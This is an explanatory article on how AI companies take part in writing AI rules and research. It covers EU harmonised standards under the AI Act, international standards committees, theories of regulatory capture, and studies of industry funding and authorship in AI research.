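# Industry funding and authorship in AI governance and technical standards

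## How companies take part in writing AI rules

Companies that develop or sell artificial intelligence (AI) also help to write the rules for it. They pay for research on its risks, support institutes that publish policy papers, send employees to the committees that draft technical standards, and respond to government requests for comment. Much of this is open and invited, but some happens in meetings that outsiders cannot attend. Researchers, campaigners and officials disagree about how much this involvement determines the content of the rules. The disagreement is sharpest in the European Union, where technical standards can have a legal effect that standards elsewhere mostly lack.

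Arnault Ioualalen's career shows one way companies take part. Ioualalen, who has a doctorate in computer science, co-founded Numalis in Montpellier in 2015. The company sells software for checking whether AI algorithms are robust, roughly whether they keep working when their inputs change a little. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*, Ioualalen has also been an expert on the international committee for AI standards since 2018, and edits its 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The head of a company that sells robustness checks therefore edits the documents on how to check robustness. This arrangement is open and ordinary. At IBM, the manager responsible for ensuring that products met safety regulations in the Americas was also a US member of the same committee, according to the American National Standards Institute's *2024 March CMF Meeting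 Speaker Biographies* (2024).

### Four routes

Paying for research is the least direct way for a company to take part in writing AI rules. A company can give grants to a university laboratory, fund doctoral students, lend computing power, or have its own scientists publish. None of this involves the company in drafting, but the research can still influence rules that refer to the "state of the art". When the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered standards for its AI law, it asked that they reflect "the generally acknowledged state of the art" (quoted in Davis and Schmidt, 2025, *Standardised bias?*). Drafters who want to know what the state of the art is will turn to published research, and whoever paid for that research had some say in which questions it took up.

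Companies also back institutes and policy papers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models. The ISO/IEC JTC 1 workshop programme that lists Ioualalen also lists the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, as a speaker, and includes endorsements from senior executives of Google and Microsoft after his biography. Someone in Meserole's position can speak for several companies at once, and speaks more as an expert than as a supplier. Companies do something similar under their own names through reports, essays and events, which marketers call thought leadership.

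Committee work is slower and more technical. Members propose wording, comment on other people's proposals and argue over them in meetings, often for years. Seats tend to go to people who have the time, and large companies can pay for their employees' time. Some companies advertise their part in the work. An Oracle executive wrote on LinkedIn that the firm was "proud to be at the forefront" of AI standardisation, a remark that opens *Bias baked in* (2025), a critical report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Participation also varies between companies. In a list that the Bureau of Indian Standards kept of its experts on the international committee, an Infosys employee stays in a working group because contributions are still coming, while an Intel employee has asked to leave it.

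Responding to consultations is the best-documented way for companies to take part. A government publishes a draft or a set of questions, and anyone may reply by a deadline. US agencies put the replies in a public file called a docket. In September 2025 the European Commission asked for views on revising the law that governs European standards. In December BusinessEurope, a federation of national business associations, replied with a position paper and a supplement, *Proposal for a revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025). But some consultations are closed. Studying a different subject, the EU's cutback of corporate sustainability rules, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) found in *By invitation only* that large companies and US-linked interests were overrepresented in limited closed-door consultations.

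### How a European standard gains legal weight

A standard is a technical specification that a body of experts has agreed. The two bodies that matter most for AI in Europe are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries (CENELEC covers electrical technology, CEN most other things). Since 1985 the EU has kept many of its product laws short, with "essential requirements" in the law and the technical detail in standards. The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, follows the same pattern. The sequence runs like this:

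1. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, pass a law that sets out what products must achieve. The AI Act puts many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring as examples. Providers of such systems must, among other things, manage their training data with practices "appropriate" to the system's purpose and run a quality management system.

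2. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request for standards. It made its first AI request in May 2023, before the Act had passed, with delivery due in April 2025. With the drafts unfinished, it made a new request in 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026, on the timeline of the Council of the EU.

3. A committee writes the drafts. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, and whose experts come from the national standards bodies. In a reply of February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission counted seven of its officials on the committee as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not vote or write.

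4. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry, in which any interested person or organisation may comment. The first AI drafts were ready for this at the end of 2025.

5. The national standards bodies vote. Normally they vote at the enquiry and again on the final text. For the AI standards, the two organisations announced exceptional measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025): a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that won the enquiry vote could go straight to publication.

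6. The Commission assesses the result against the law and its own request. Its officials work from a checklist, which covers such things as whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether somebody else could reproduce the tests. They can turn a standard down, but they have no power to interfere in its technical content.

7. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

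8. From then on, a firm that follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity: the authorities take it to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

A European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law is a harmonised standard. Its legal weight comes almost entirely from its citation in the Official Journal. The newsletter writer adamleonsmith notes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies could in theory adopt documents that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", and adoption alone would create no presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements in question, so a firm that follows a standard on quality management gets no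 presumption that it meets the requirements on biased training data.

EN 18286, on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems, was the first AI standard to complete the full process. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision had appeared in the Official Journal. The standard came well before most of the duties it supports. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, and the Act will not apply in full until 2028.

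Firms don't have to follow a harmonised standard and may meet the law in another way. But a provider that does so has to work out for itself what "appropriate" data management is and persuade an authority that it is right, while a competitor that followed the standard is presumed to comply. Most firms will want that presumption, so the wording of a voluntary standard can matter as much as the wording of the law.

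Public authorities keep some control after a standard is cited. A member state or the Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission can also write its own technical rules, known as common specifications, when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so for AI but would reconsider if the standards proved deficient. In October it proposed a new regulation on standards that sets clearer deadlines for drafters. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes common specifications under the proposal as a "targeted fallback measure". The Commission expects the changes to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four.

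### Standards and guidance without that legal effect

ISO and IEC are the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, and their members are also national bodies. Ioualalen sits on their joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The committee's *JTC 1 SC 42 Business Plan 2024* (2024) describes the national bodies' experts as "essential to our work". The national bodies also vote on drafts and choose whether to adopt the finished text in their own countries. An ISO/IEC standard is not binding by itself. Companies follow it because customers ask for it, a certificate helps to sell a product, or a government has written it into a contract or a law.

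The two levels are connected, though, because European drafters have to take international standards into account. JTC 21, for example, has approved a technical specification on unwanted bias that it took from an ISO/IEC document. A company that helps write a text for SC 42 may therefore find it used in Europe too. Davis and Schmidt note that in January 2025 the Commission moved to stop such uncritical borrowing with a draft request that set clearer limits on references to outside standards.

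The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency within the Department of Commerce, has no committee of national delegates and holds no vote. Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, is voluntary guidance. Companies send comments and attend workshops, but NIST's own staff settle the text. Anyone who wants to know how industry affected a NIST document has to compare the drafts with the comments. For a European standard, that evidence would be in the committee's minutes, which the public cannot see.

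### Why firms are wanted, and why critics worry

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission defends industry's place on JTC 21 by arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that private firms are the main users of the result. The case for expertise is stronger in AI than in most fields. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists what makes AI systems hard to standardise, including behaviour that varies from one run to the next and a heavy dependence on data. The people who have seen such systems fail in use, and who hold the data on those failures, mostly work for the companies that built them, so a committee without them could easily write a test that nobody can run. These companies also have the duty to comply, and a standard they cannot follow does not protect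 anyone.

Critics point out that a firm gains if a rule it must obey is weak, so its expert advice may be biased. A firm can also gain from a strict rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose a standard requires paperwork that costs €400,000 a year whatever the size of the firm. A company with sales of €2 billion spends 0.02% of them on it, while a start-up with sales of €4 million spends 10%. Other firms sell help with compliance. Numalis, for example, would presumably benefit more from a demanding robustness standard than from a lax one. Companies on a committee may therefore have conflicting interests, and their influence need not make rules weaker.

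Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) mainly criticises the subject matter of the AI Act's standards. Harmonised standards have usually dealt with things like machine safety or chemicals in toys, and the group says the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, transparency and fairness. Davis and Schmidt, legal scholars who are more sympathetic to standards, also see a real difficulty here. How much bias in a hiring system is too much is a question of values, and Parliament left a good part of the answer to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. The committee lacks the authority to answer it alone, and interested parties may not agree on an answer. Industry's presence did not create that problem, and removing every company employee from the committee would not solve it.

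Secrecy makes the worry harder to settle. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents internal, and their code of conduct stops participants from revealing who said what, or for whom they work, without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that rules with legal effect should not be made this way. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the public's right to see the law does not cover drafts and minutes. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the EU's Court of Justice had required access to finished standards but had taken no position on drafting documents. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but two days later published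 a request that the Commission do more, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission's legal argument may well be right, but it means the public can read a standard only after the debate over its content has ended.

### Presence, influence and capture

People who argue about industry's role in AI rules often conflate three claims. Presence means that companies took part by having a seat, paying for a study or sending in a comment. Influence means that their participation changed the outcome. Capture, a much stronger claim, means that the industry's own efforts have made a rule or regulator serve it at the public's expense.

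Evidence that someone helped write a standard does not show that they changed its content or that the change harmed anyone. Ioualalen's biography shows participation in the 24029 series, but not which sentences would read differently under another editor or whether anyone is worse off for them. The same caution applies to ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting. It contributed to EN 18286 "from the beginning", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), but this too shows only participation. Influence is not necessarily bad, since an engineer who persuades a committee to drop a test that gives a different answer every time has improved the standard.

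The Commission's guidelines on lawmaking, which Kergueno and colleagues quote, use "regulatory capture" to mean skewed conclusions promoted by "specific constituencies", and recommend wide and open consultation to avoid it. That is sensible advice, but the balance of a consultation doesn't determine whether the resulting rule is good. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter says anyone who alleges capture should state the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and show that industry action plausibly caused the shift.

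## What theories of capture predict, and what would prove it

Carpenter's three demands are hard to meet without some idea of what capture looks like, and scholars disagree about that. One theory predicts strict rules that large companies welcome, while another predicts officials who sincerely agree with the companies, though nobody has ever paid or pressured them.

### Rules that an industry asks for

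In the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something with a demand and a supply. Industries demand it because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as shutting rivals out of a market. Politicians supply it because a small group with a lot at stake will organise and reward them, while each member of the public loses too little to notice. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in the article, though readers have associated the two ever since.

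For AI, the theory predicts that the largest developers will ask for licences, compulsory audits and heavy documentation, and will often get them, because a cost that a large company barely notices can put a start-up out of business. But big firms aren't necessarily responsible for a rule that hurts small firms more. Sam Peltzman, an economist who built on Stigler's theory, allows for this in an essay discussed in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies bear the high cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective more easily than small innovators do. The US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Both sets of rules may still have done good on balance.

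Much of the recent worry is instead that firms get rules weakened or enforcement relaxed. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this "corrosive capture" and think most complaints of recent decades have been about it. The 17 policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) likewise feared mainly missing, weak or lopsided AI rules. But if critics treat a strict AI law as evidence that incumbents wanted a barrier to competitors, and a weak one as evidence that they wanted relief, no law could count against the theory. To predict anything, critics have to say beforehand which companies want which rule.

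Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the routes to capture that economists had proposed by then, including biased expert advice and the movement of staff between agencies and companies. Both matter for AI because agencies struggle to hire specialists whom the companies also want. The review also covers a more hopeful possibility, that officials who want a company job enforce the rules strictly to show their competence.

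*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes Dal Bó's broad definition of capture, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, an engineer who persuades a committee to drop an unworkable test has captured the committee. *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013), by the political scientist Susan Yackee, defines capture more narrowly, as control of an agency's decisions by a group outside it. Neither definition mentions harm, so a study that finds "capture" in either sense may have found only influence.

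### Influence without bribes

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes information capture, in which a party gains control over a rule by supplying so much information that processing it wears down everyone else. Wagner argues that the procedure for making US federal rules allows this. An agency must consider the comments it receives and answer the significant ones, or a court may strike the rule down. Comments have no length limit, so a company can submit thousands of pages of accurate technical detail that the agency has to work through. Groups with two or three staff cannot keep up, so they comment on general principles and drop out when the argument turns to definitions and test methods, leaving the agency to negotiate the details with the companies.

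Sidney Shapiro, another legal scholar, describes a similar problem in *Old and New Capture*, which can also arise when officials are entirely loyal. Regulators may try to serve the public but fail because procedure has bogged down their work and legislators have cut their budgets.

If Wagner's theory holds for AI, companies will dominate the technical parts of a consultation much more than the general parts, and most changes to a draft will be in its technical definitions. The theory is about officials having too much information, but AI companies can also benefit when officials have too little. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that technology companies generate and control the data that researchers would need to study their products' effects. For example, a regulator has to ask the company for a chatbot's conversation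 logs, whereas it can measure a factory's smoke itself.

The legal scholar James Kwak's theory of cultural capture does not rely on documentary evidence. His paper *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* argues that many US financial regulators went along with deregulation before the 2008 crisis because they had come to believe it was good for the public. According to ProMarket, an online magazine from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Kwak identified three mechanisms. Regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people in their social networks. In AI, many officials, safety researchers and laboratory staff have studied in the same departments and attend the same conferences. Kwak's theory predicts that these officials will come to share the laboratories' sense of which risks are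 serious and which are a distraction. It does not predict that they will be lenient, since laboratory staff may be sincerely frightened of some risks.

Kwak concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that cultural capture is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and data on which regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children are hard to find. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, found seven descriptions of the concept and ten proposed mechanisms, and offers 33 behavioural indicators to help future studies measure it. With so many descriptions, two researchers could agree on all the facts about an agency and still disagree about whether it has been captured.

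The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how companies can benefit from other people's sincere campaigns. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained from the same laws because they closed the legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers had good reason to contribute money quietly. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, arguing that the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. Andreessen funds AI start-ups, so he was an interested party too. Yandle's theory predicts that AI rules will pass most easily when safety campaigners and established companies back the same text. It does not address whether the campaigners are wrong, and a rule that bootleggers support may still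 be a good rule.

### Who wins on a standards committee

Most of these theories concern public agencies. The most developed theory for standards bodies comes from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, whose *The New Global Rulers* (2011) draws on surveys of companies in the United States and Europe. A standard favours companies whose products already comply, because the others must pay to redesign theirs. Money helps a company get a standard that suits it, but Büthe and Mattli argue that timing and organisation matter more than people expect. A committee settles much of a standard when it chooses the scope and the first draft, so a company that arrives later has to persuade others to reopen what they have agreed.

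How a country organises standards work determines whether its companies hear about international projects in time and whether their objections carry weight. Most European countries have one national standards body, whose committee on each subject (a mirror committee) collects views and sends delegates with a single position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and its companies have tended to learn of international projects late and to take differing positions. Büthe and Mattli found that European firms were therefore better placed in ISO and IEC than the size of the American economy would suggest.

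For AI, this theory predicts that the companies that helped write the earliest international drafts, including some small ones, will gain most. It also predicts that they will have an indirect advantage in Europe, because JTC 21 has adopted at least one text that ISO and IEC experts wrote first. A researcher could check this against the dates of proposals and successive drafts, if the standards bodies released them. But the theory is about which companies gain at the expense of others, and a committee could favour early German firms over late American ones without leaving the public worse off.

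### When lobbying helps

Some economists think lobbying often improves decisions because companies give officials information they lack, free of charge. Companies may leave out whatever hurts them, but Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that this does less harm when officials can check what companies tell them. An official who knows which facts matter will assume that anything missing is bad news, so a company gains little by hiding it. Even a naive official can do well if the companies have opposed interests, because each will report the facts that the others left out. Gary Becker (1983) added that wasteful rules tend to provoke resistance, because the people who pay for the waste have a reason to lobby against it.

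AI companies oppose one another on many questions. Rules that suit companies selling access to closed models would hurt those that publish their models for anyone to download. Businesses that buy AI systems want their suppliers to carry the legal liability, and publishers and developers want opposite things from copyright law. On such questions, an official who listens to all sides may end up well informed.

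The argument has two weak points in this field. First, officials often cannot check what an AI company tells them, because the company holds the data. Second, some people who stand to lose have no company on their side. A job applicant rejected by a hiring system may not know that a system was involved, and no firm makes money by arguing the applicant's case. Carpenter and Moss also expect companies to agree more easily on lighter rules than on barriers to entry, because lighter rules can benefit all of them while barriers hurt some. The rival theory and the theories of capture therefore make different predictions only on certain questions. The best place to look for capture is a rule that the whole industry agreed on and that affected people had no organisation to represent them on.

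### A regulator as the prize

Some writers use capture theory to argue against creating an AI regulator. Dickinson, a law professor, argues that an AI agency would depend on the dominant companies for its knowledge, and that they would present their internal practices as best practice, knowing that smaller rivals would struggle to follow them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Ball accepts that AI companies would shape the rules but doubts that they are the main danger, since technology firms have rarely lobbied for legal barriers against competitors in recent decades. Ball sees a greater risk that lawyers, doctors, teachers' organisations and media companies would use a single powerful regulator to hold back products that compete with them. One example Ball cites is a Nevada bill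 that would require a licensed professional to review an AI system's work.

Ball would instead let several private bodies certify AI developers, under government authorisation. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Capturing any one certifier would be less valuable, but companies could choose the most lenient one. Carpenter and Moss describe banks doing this with competing regulators. Ball acknowledges that this could cause a race to the bottom and proposes safeguards, so the dispute is about whether those safeguards would work.

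Neither argument shows that having no regulator is safer. Dickinson ends by offering a choice between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be", a bleaker conclusion than the article's own evidence supports. If companies can obtain rules that suit them, they can also block rules that don't, so an investigator should be as suspicious of a defeated AI bill as of a successful one.

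### Carpenter's capture test

For Carpenter and Moss, capture has to be repeated and deliberate, the product of "the intent and action of the industry itself". Carpenter's test therefore asks anyone who alleges it to do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in terms definite enough for somebody else to show that they are mistaken.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
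3. Show that the industry acted in pursuit of the shift, meaning to bring it about, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A rule that matches an industry's wishes does not by itself prove capture. The industry and the public may have wanted the same thing, or officials may have weighed the industry's interests among others, as they are supposed to. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, say that few studies linking agency decisions to industry wishes have ruled out these explanations. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who argued that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

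Capture scholars have often inferred capture from weak evidence. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would grow friendlier to the railways over time and would satisfy the public in the meantime. Writers have quoted the letter for decades as proof that the railways captured the Commission, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only that one man with a stake in the matter expected them to. A century later the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to US limits on cotton dust, and inferred that they now valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. They may have, but rules also persist because they are hard to change or popular with the public.

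Carpenter and Moss think the old US system of airline regulation, under which the Civil Aeronautics Board kept new carriers out of the market, comes closest to meeting their standard for proving capture. Even there, they think the proof of industry action is incomplete. They accept that such a high standard will leave some real capture undetected because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

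Dickinson's account of California's 2018 privacy law makes capture plausible but does not meet the test, because it states no public interest from which the law departed. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights. Legislators rushed through their own statute to head it off, and according to Dickinson they relied partly on wording from industry lobbyists that softened it. According to the state's own assessment, small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the costs. The industry clearly acted, and policy clearly moved in its direction compared with the initiative. But Dickinson expressly declines to say that the initiative would have made good policy, and grants that the law expanded users' rights.

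Such a case may be what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which special interests reduce the public benefit of a regulation but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced entirely. People who allege capture tend to go straight to calling for abolition, which weak capture does not justify.

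Defining the public interest is often the hardest part of proving capture. In an essay republished by ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a practical test: compare what the agency did with the statute the legislature passed. For European AI standards, this would mean comparing the standard with the AI Act. The test is useful, but it misses any influence companies had on the statute itself, and the Act's call for "appropriate" data management gives a researcher little to compare a standard with.

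Suppose an early draft of a standard required vendors to test hiring systems on applicants of every age group, and the published text leaves the matter to each vendor. Comparing the two texts would show the change, but a critic would first have to explain why the Act calls for the stricter version. The critic would then need the proposal that deleted the requirement, the name of its author's employer, and some sign that the committee accepted it because companies pressed for it, rather than because, say, a national delegation had shown that the test gave unreliable results. CEN and CENELEC keep those documents internal, so a failure to prove capture of a European standard may mean only that outsiders could not see the evidence.

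### How money shifts research without corrupting anyone

Companies can also influence rules through the research that rule-makers read. Researchers in several fields have found that sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do, a pattern known as the funding effect. Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) shows that this effect can arise without the money changing any researcher's mind.

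Their main case is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which takes years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats went away, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published many papers and gained influence, including as chair of a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. The quick method became standard, even among researchers with no industry money. Then a large randomised trial measured deaths and found that the drugs increased them. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands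 of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth held the same views before the companies became involved, and they never had to change anyone's mind. They gave more resources to researchers who already used a method that suited the companies, and the ordinary rewards of science then helped that method spread. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection.

In simulations, industry funding could mislead a research community even when money biased none of its researchers. Each community had 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, one that succeeded 50% of the time and one that succeeded 45%. Each researcher tested the treatment that looked better so far, shared the results, and updated by Bayes' rule. Their methods of measuring success differed slightly, and some favored the worse treatment. Occasionally a researcher left, and the newcomer copied the method of an existing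 one, most likely a productive one. Industry paid for extra trials by researchers whose methods made the worse treatment look good. Even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made it less likely still. The effect vanished when all the researchers used the same method, because industry had nobody to select.

Public funding can make industry influence worse, at least in Holman and Bruner's model. When they added a public agency that funded the most productive researchers, the researchers industry favoured won those grants too, because industry money had already raised their output. The agency helped only when it ignored industry-funded work when judging productivity.

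A simulation cannot show how often this happens, but the conditions for it exist in AI. Researchers disagree about how to study AI's risks, and some methods cost companies less than others. A test that a laboratory can run on a model in an afternoon suits a developer better than a two-year study of what happened to the people the model assessed. If companies fund such tests generously, they may become the "generally acknowledged state of the art" that the European Commission told drafters to follow. A better check for this is whether a researcher used the same methods before the money arrived, as Morganroth did, because evidence of the funding alone would not reveal it. Even then, the case might not meet Carpenter's test, because a company that simply funds work it admires has not set out to shift policy.

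### Selective sharing: a worked example

The tobacco industry used a different method, which depends on choosing among results. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, split it into two tactics, neither of which requires inventing data. In selective sharing, a company publicises independent studies that suit it. In biased production, it runs its own studies and publishes only the convenient ones.

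Both tactics work because honest studies sometimes come out wrong by chance. Suppose a regulator is comparing two ways to check hiring software for bias. The familiar in-house check catches a planted fault 50% of the time. An outside audit catches it 55% of the time, but nobody knows yet that it is better, and software vendors would rather not pay for it. If each study runs the audit ten times, about 26% of studies will show a success rate below 50%. If each runs it a hundred times, only about 13% will.

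Suppose the vendors' association pays for 1,000 trials, divides them into studies as it likes, and publishes only the studies in which the audit does worse than 50%.

| How the association divides 1,000 trials | Studies it can expect to publish | Average success rate in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of 1 trial | 450 | 0% |
| 100 studies of 10 trials | 26 | 35% |
| 10 studies of 100 trials | 1 or 2 | 47% |
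| 1 study of 1,000 trials | almost certainly none | – |

A reader who sees only the 26 ten-trial studies has about 260 trials with 91 successes, so the audit seems to work 35% of the time and looks clearly worse than the in-house check. If the reader initially thought the audit was equally likely to have a success rate of 55% or 45%, then by Bayes' rule each success multiplies the odds in favour of 55% by 11/9, and each failure multiplies them by 9/11. The published studies contain 78 more failures than successes, which leaves odds of about six million to one against the true rate of 55%. All 1,000 trials together, with about 550 successes, would have given odds of about 500 million to one in favour of it.

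Small studies help the association because they are wrong more often and their errors are larger. With ten studies of a hundred trials each, the association has about one chance in four of finding nothing to publish. If it gets one study with 47 successes, an open-minded reader ends up at odds of only about three to one against the audit.

The reader mistakes the published studies for all the studies. If the audit succeeded only 45% of the time, about 50 of the 100 small studies would have found a success rate below half. Only 26 did, which is good evidence for the audit, but the reader has to know about the other 74 to see this.

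In Weatherall and colleagues' own model, policymakers are better informed than this reader because they also hear directly from some of the scientists. Even so, in many simulations the scientists settled on the right answer while the policymakers became nearly certain of the wrong one. Policymakers did better when they consulted more scientists, when the real difference between the options was larger, and when individual studies were bigger. If they listened to a fixed number of scientists, a larger scientific community often left them worse off under selective sharing, because it produced more misleading results for the propagandist to pass on.

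In the model, policymakers take every study at face value, whoever sends it. Real officials know that a trade association has an interest and can discount what it submits, so the model probably overstates the danger from sponsors who are open about their role. The model fits better when studies reach officials through journals, news reports or institutes whose funding they do not know.

Technology companies have more room for biased production than most, because they can run experiments on their own users in private. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts together. They know of no published Facebook research on a failed measure against hate speech. They suspect some measures did fail, but cannot prove it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the published measure was the company's first attempt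 or the first that appeared to work.

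## Who funds and writes AI research, and which risks it studies

In Holman and Bruner's simulations, company money misled a whole field without changing any researcher's mind. Studies of company involvement in AI research have mostly counted professors with company grants, papers with company authors, and the subjects those papers cover. These counts are good evidence that companies are present in the field, but much weaker evidence of how much they influence it.

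### Counting grants and authors

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies with the tobacco companies that had paid for health research since the 1950s. They listed the 267 research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and searched their websites and CVs for funding from 14 large technology companies. They could determine whether 149 of the professors had received such funding, and 77 of those (52%) had received a grant or award. Among professors with at least one paper on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had.

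Both percentages exclude professors whose funding is unknown. The ethics group's share would be 39% if none of its excluded professors had taken company money and 71% if all of them had. Among AI professors in general, 48 of 83 (58%) had company funding, the same share as in the ethics group. So the figures give no sign that companies singled out people who write about AI's harms.

Under a broader definition that includes doctoral funding, internships and past jobs, 97% of the ethics group had some tie to a technology company. That definition has no time limit, so an old internship counts as much as a current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent. Lawsuits had forced tobacco companies to make their files public, but nothing comparable had happened to technology companies.

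According to a summary of *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) by MIT Sloan, the business school where two of them worked, about 70% of people with an AI doctorate were taking jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Industry's models were on average 29 times larger than those of universities. Companies also built 96% of each year's largest models and 91% of the models the field used to measure its progress.

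The largest count of industry authorship is in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), which used software to identify author affiliations in 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. At least one author worked for a company in 27.65% of the papers, and in more than a third of those from 2024. Companies wrote only 2.7% of the papers without outside co-authors. Company researchers were authors on 35% of papers at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, and on 18% of workshop papers, which other researchers are less likely to read.

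### Following the money

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines who funded 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Its data come from Scopus, a publication database that records the funders named in papers' acknowledgements.

The search produced 78,333 funder names. One person looked up the 4,206 names that appeared at least ten times online and marked a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. Merging variants such as "Amazon" and "Amazon Research" left 216 companies. Software then searched the rarer names for close matches to those companies. "Big Tech" in the title therefore means any company identified by this procedure.

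Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The drop in 2022 may only reflect companies starting to publish on their own websites. These shares are far below Bosten and Kleinberg's, partly because a company that pays its own staff to write a paper has no grant to acknowledge. A figure for industry's share of AI research is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it measures funding or authorship.

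Other researchers cite company-funded papers more. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit money and 10 for papers that named no funder. Gnewuch and Ruas give more prominence to a different comparison, in which 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. That comparison is unsound because it divides each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) by its number of papers. The h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so a small group scores well even when its papers are cited no more often. The threshold for counting as highly cited also differed, at 570 citations for company-funded papers and 893 for publicly funded ones.

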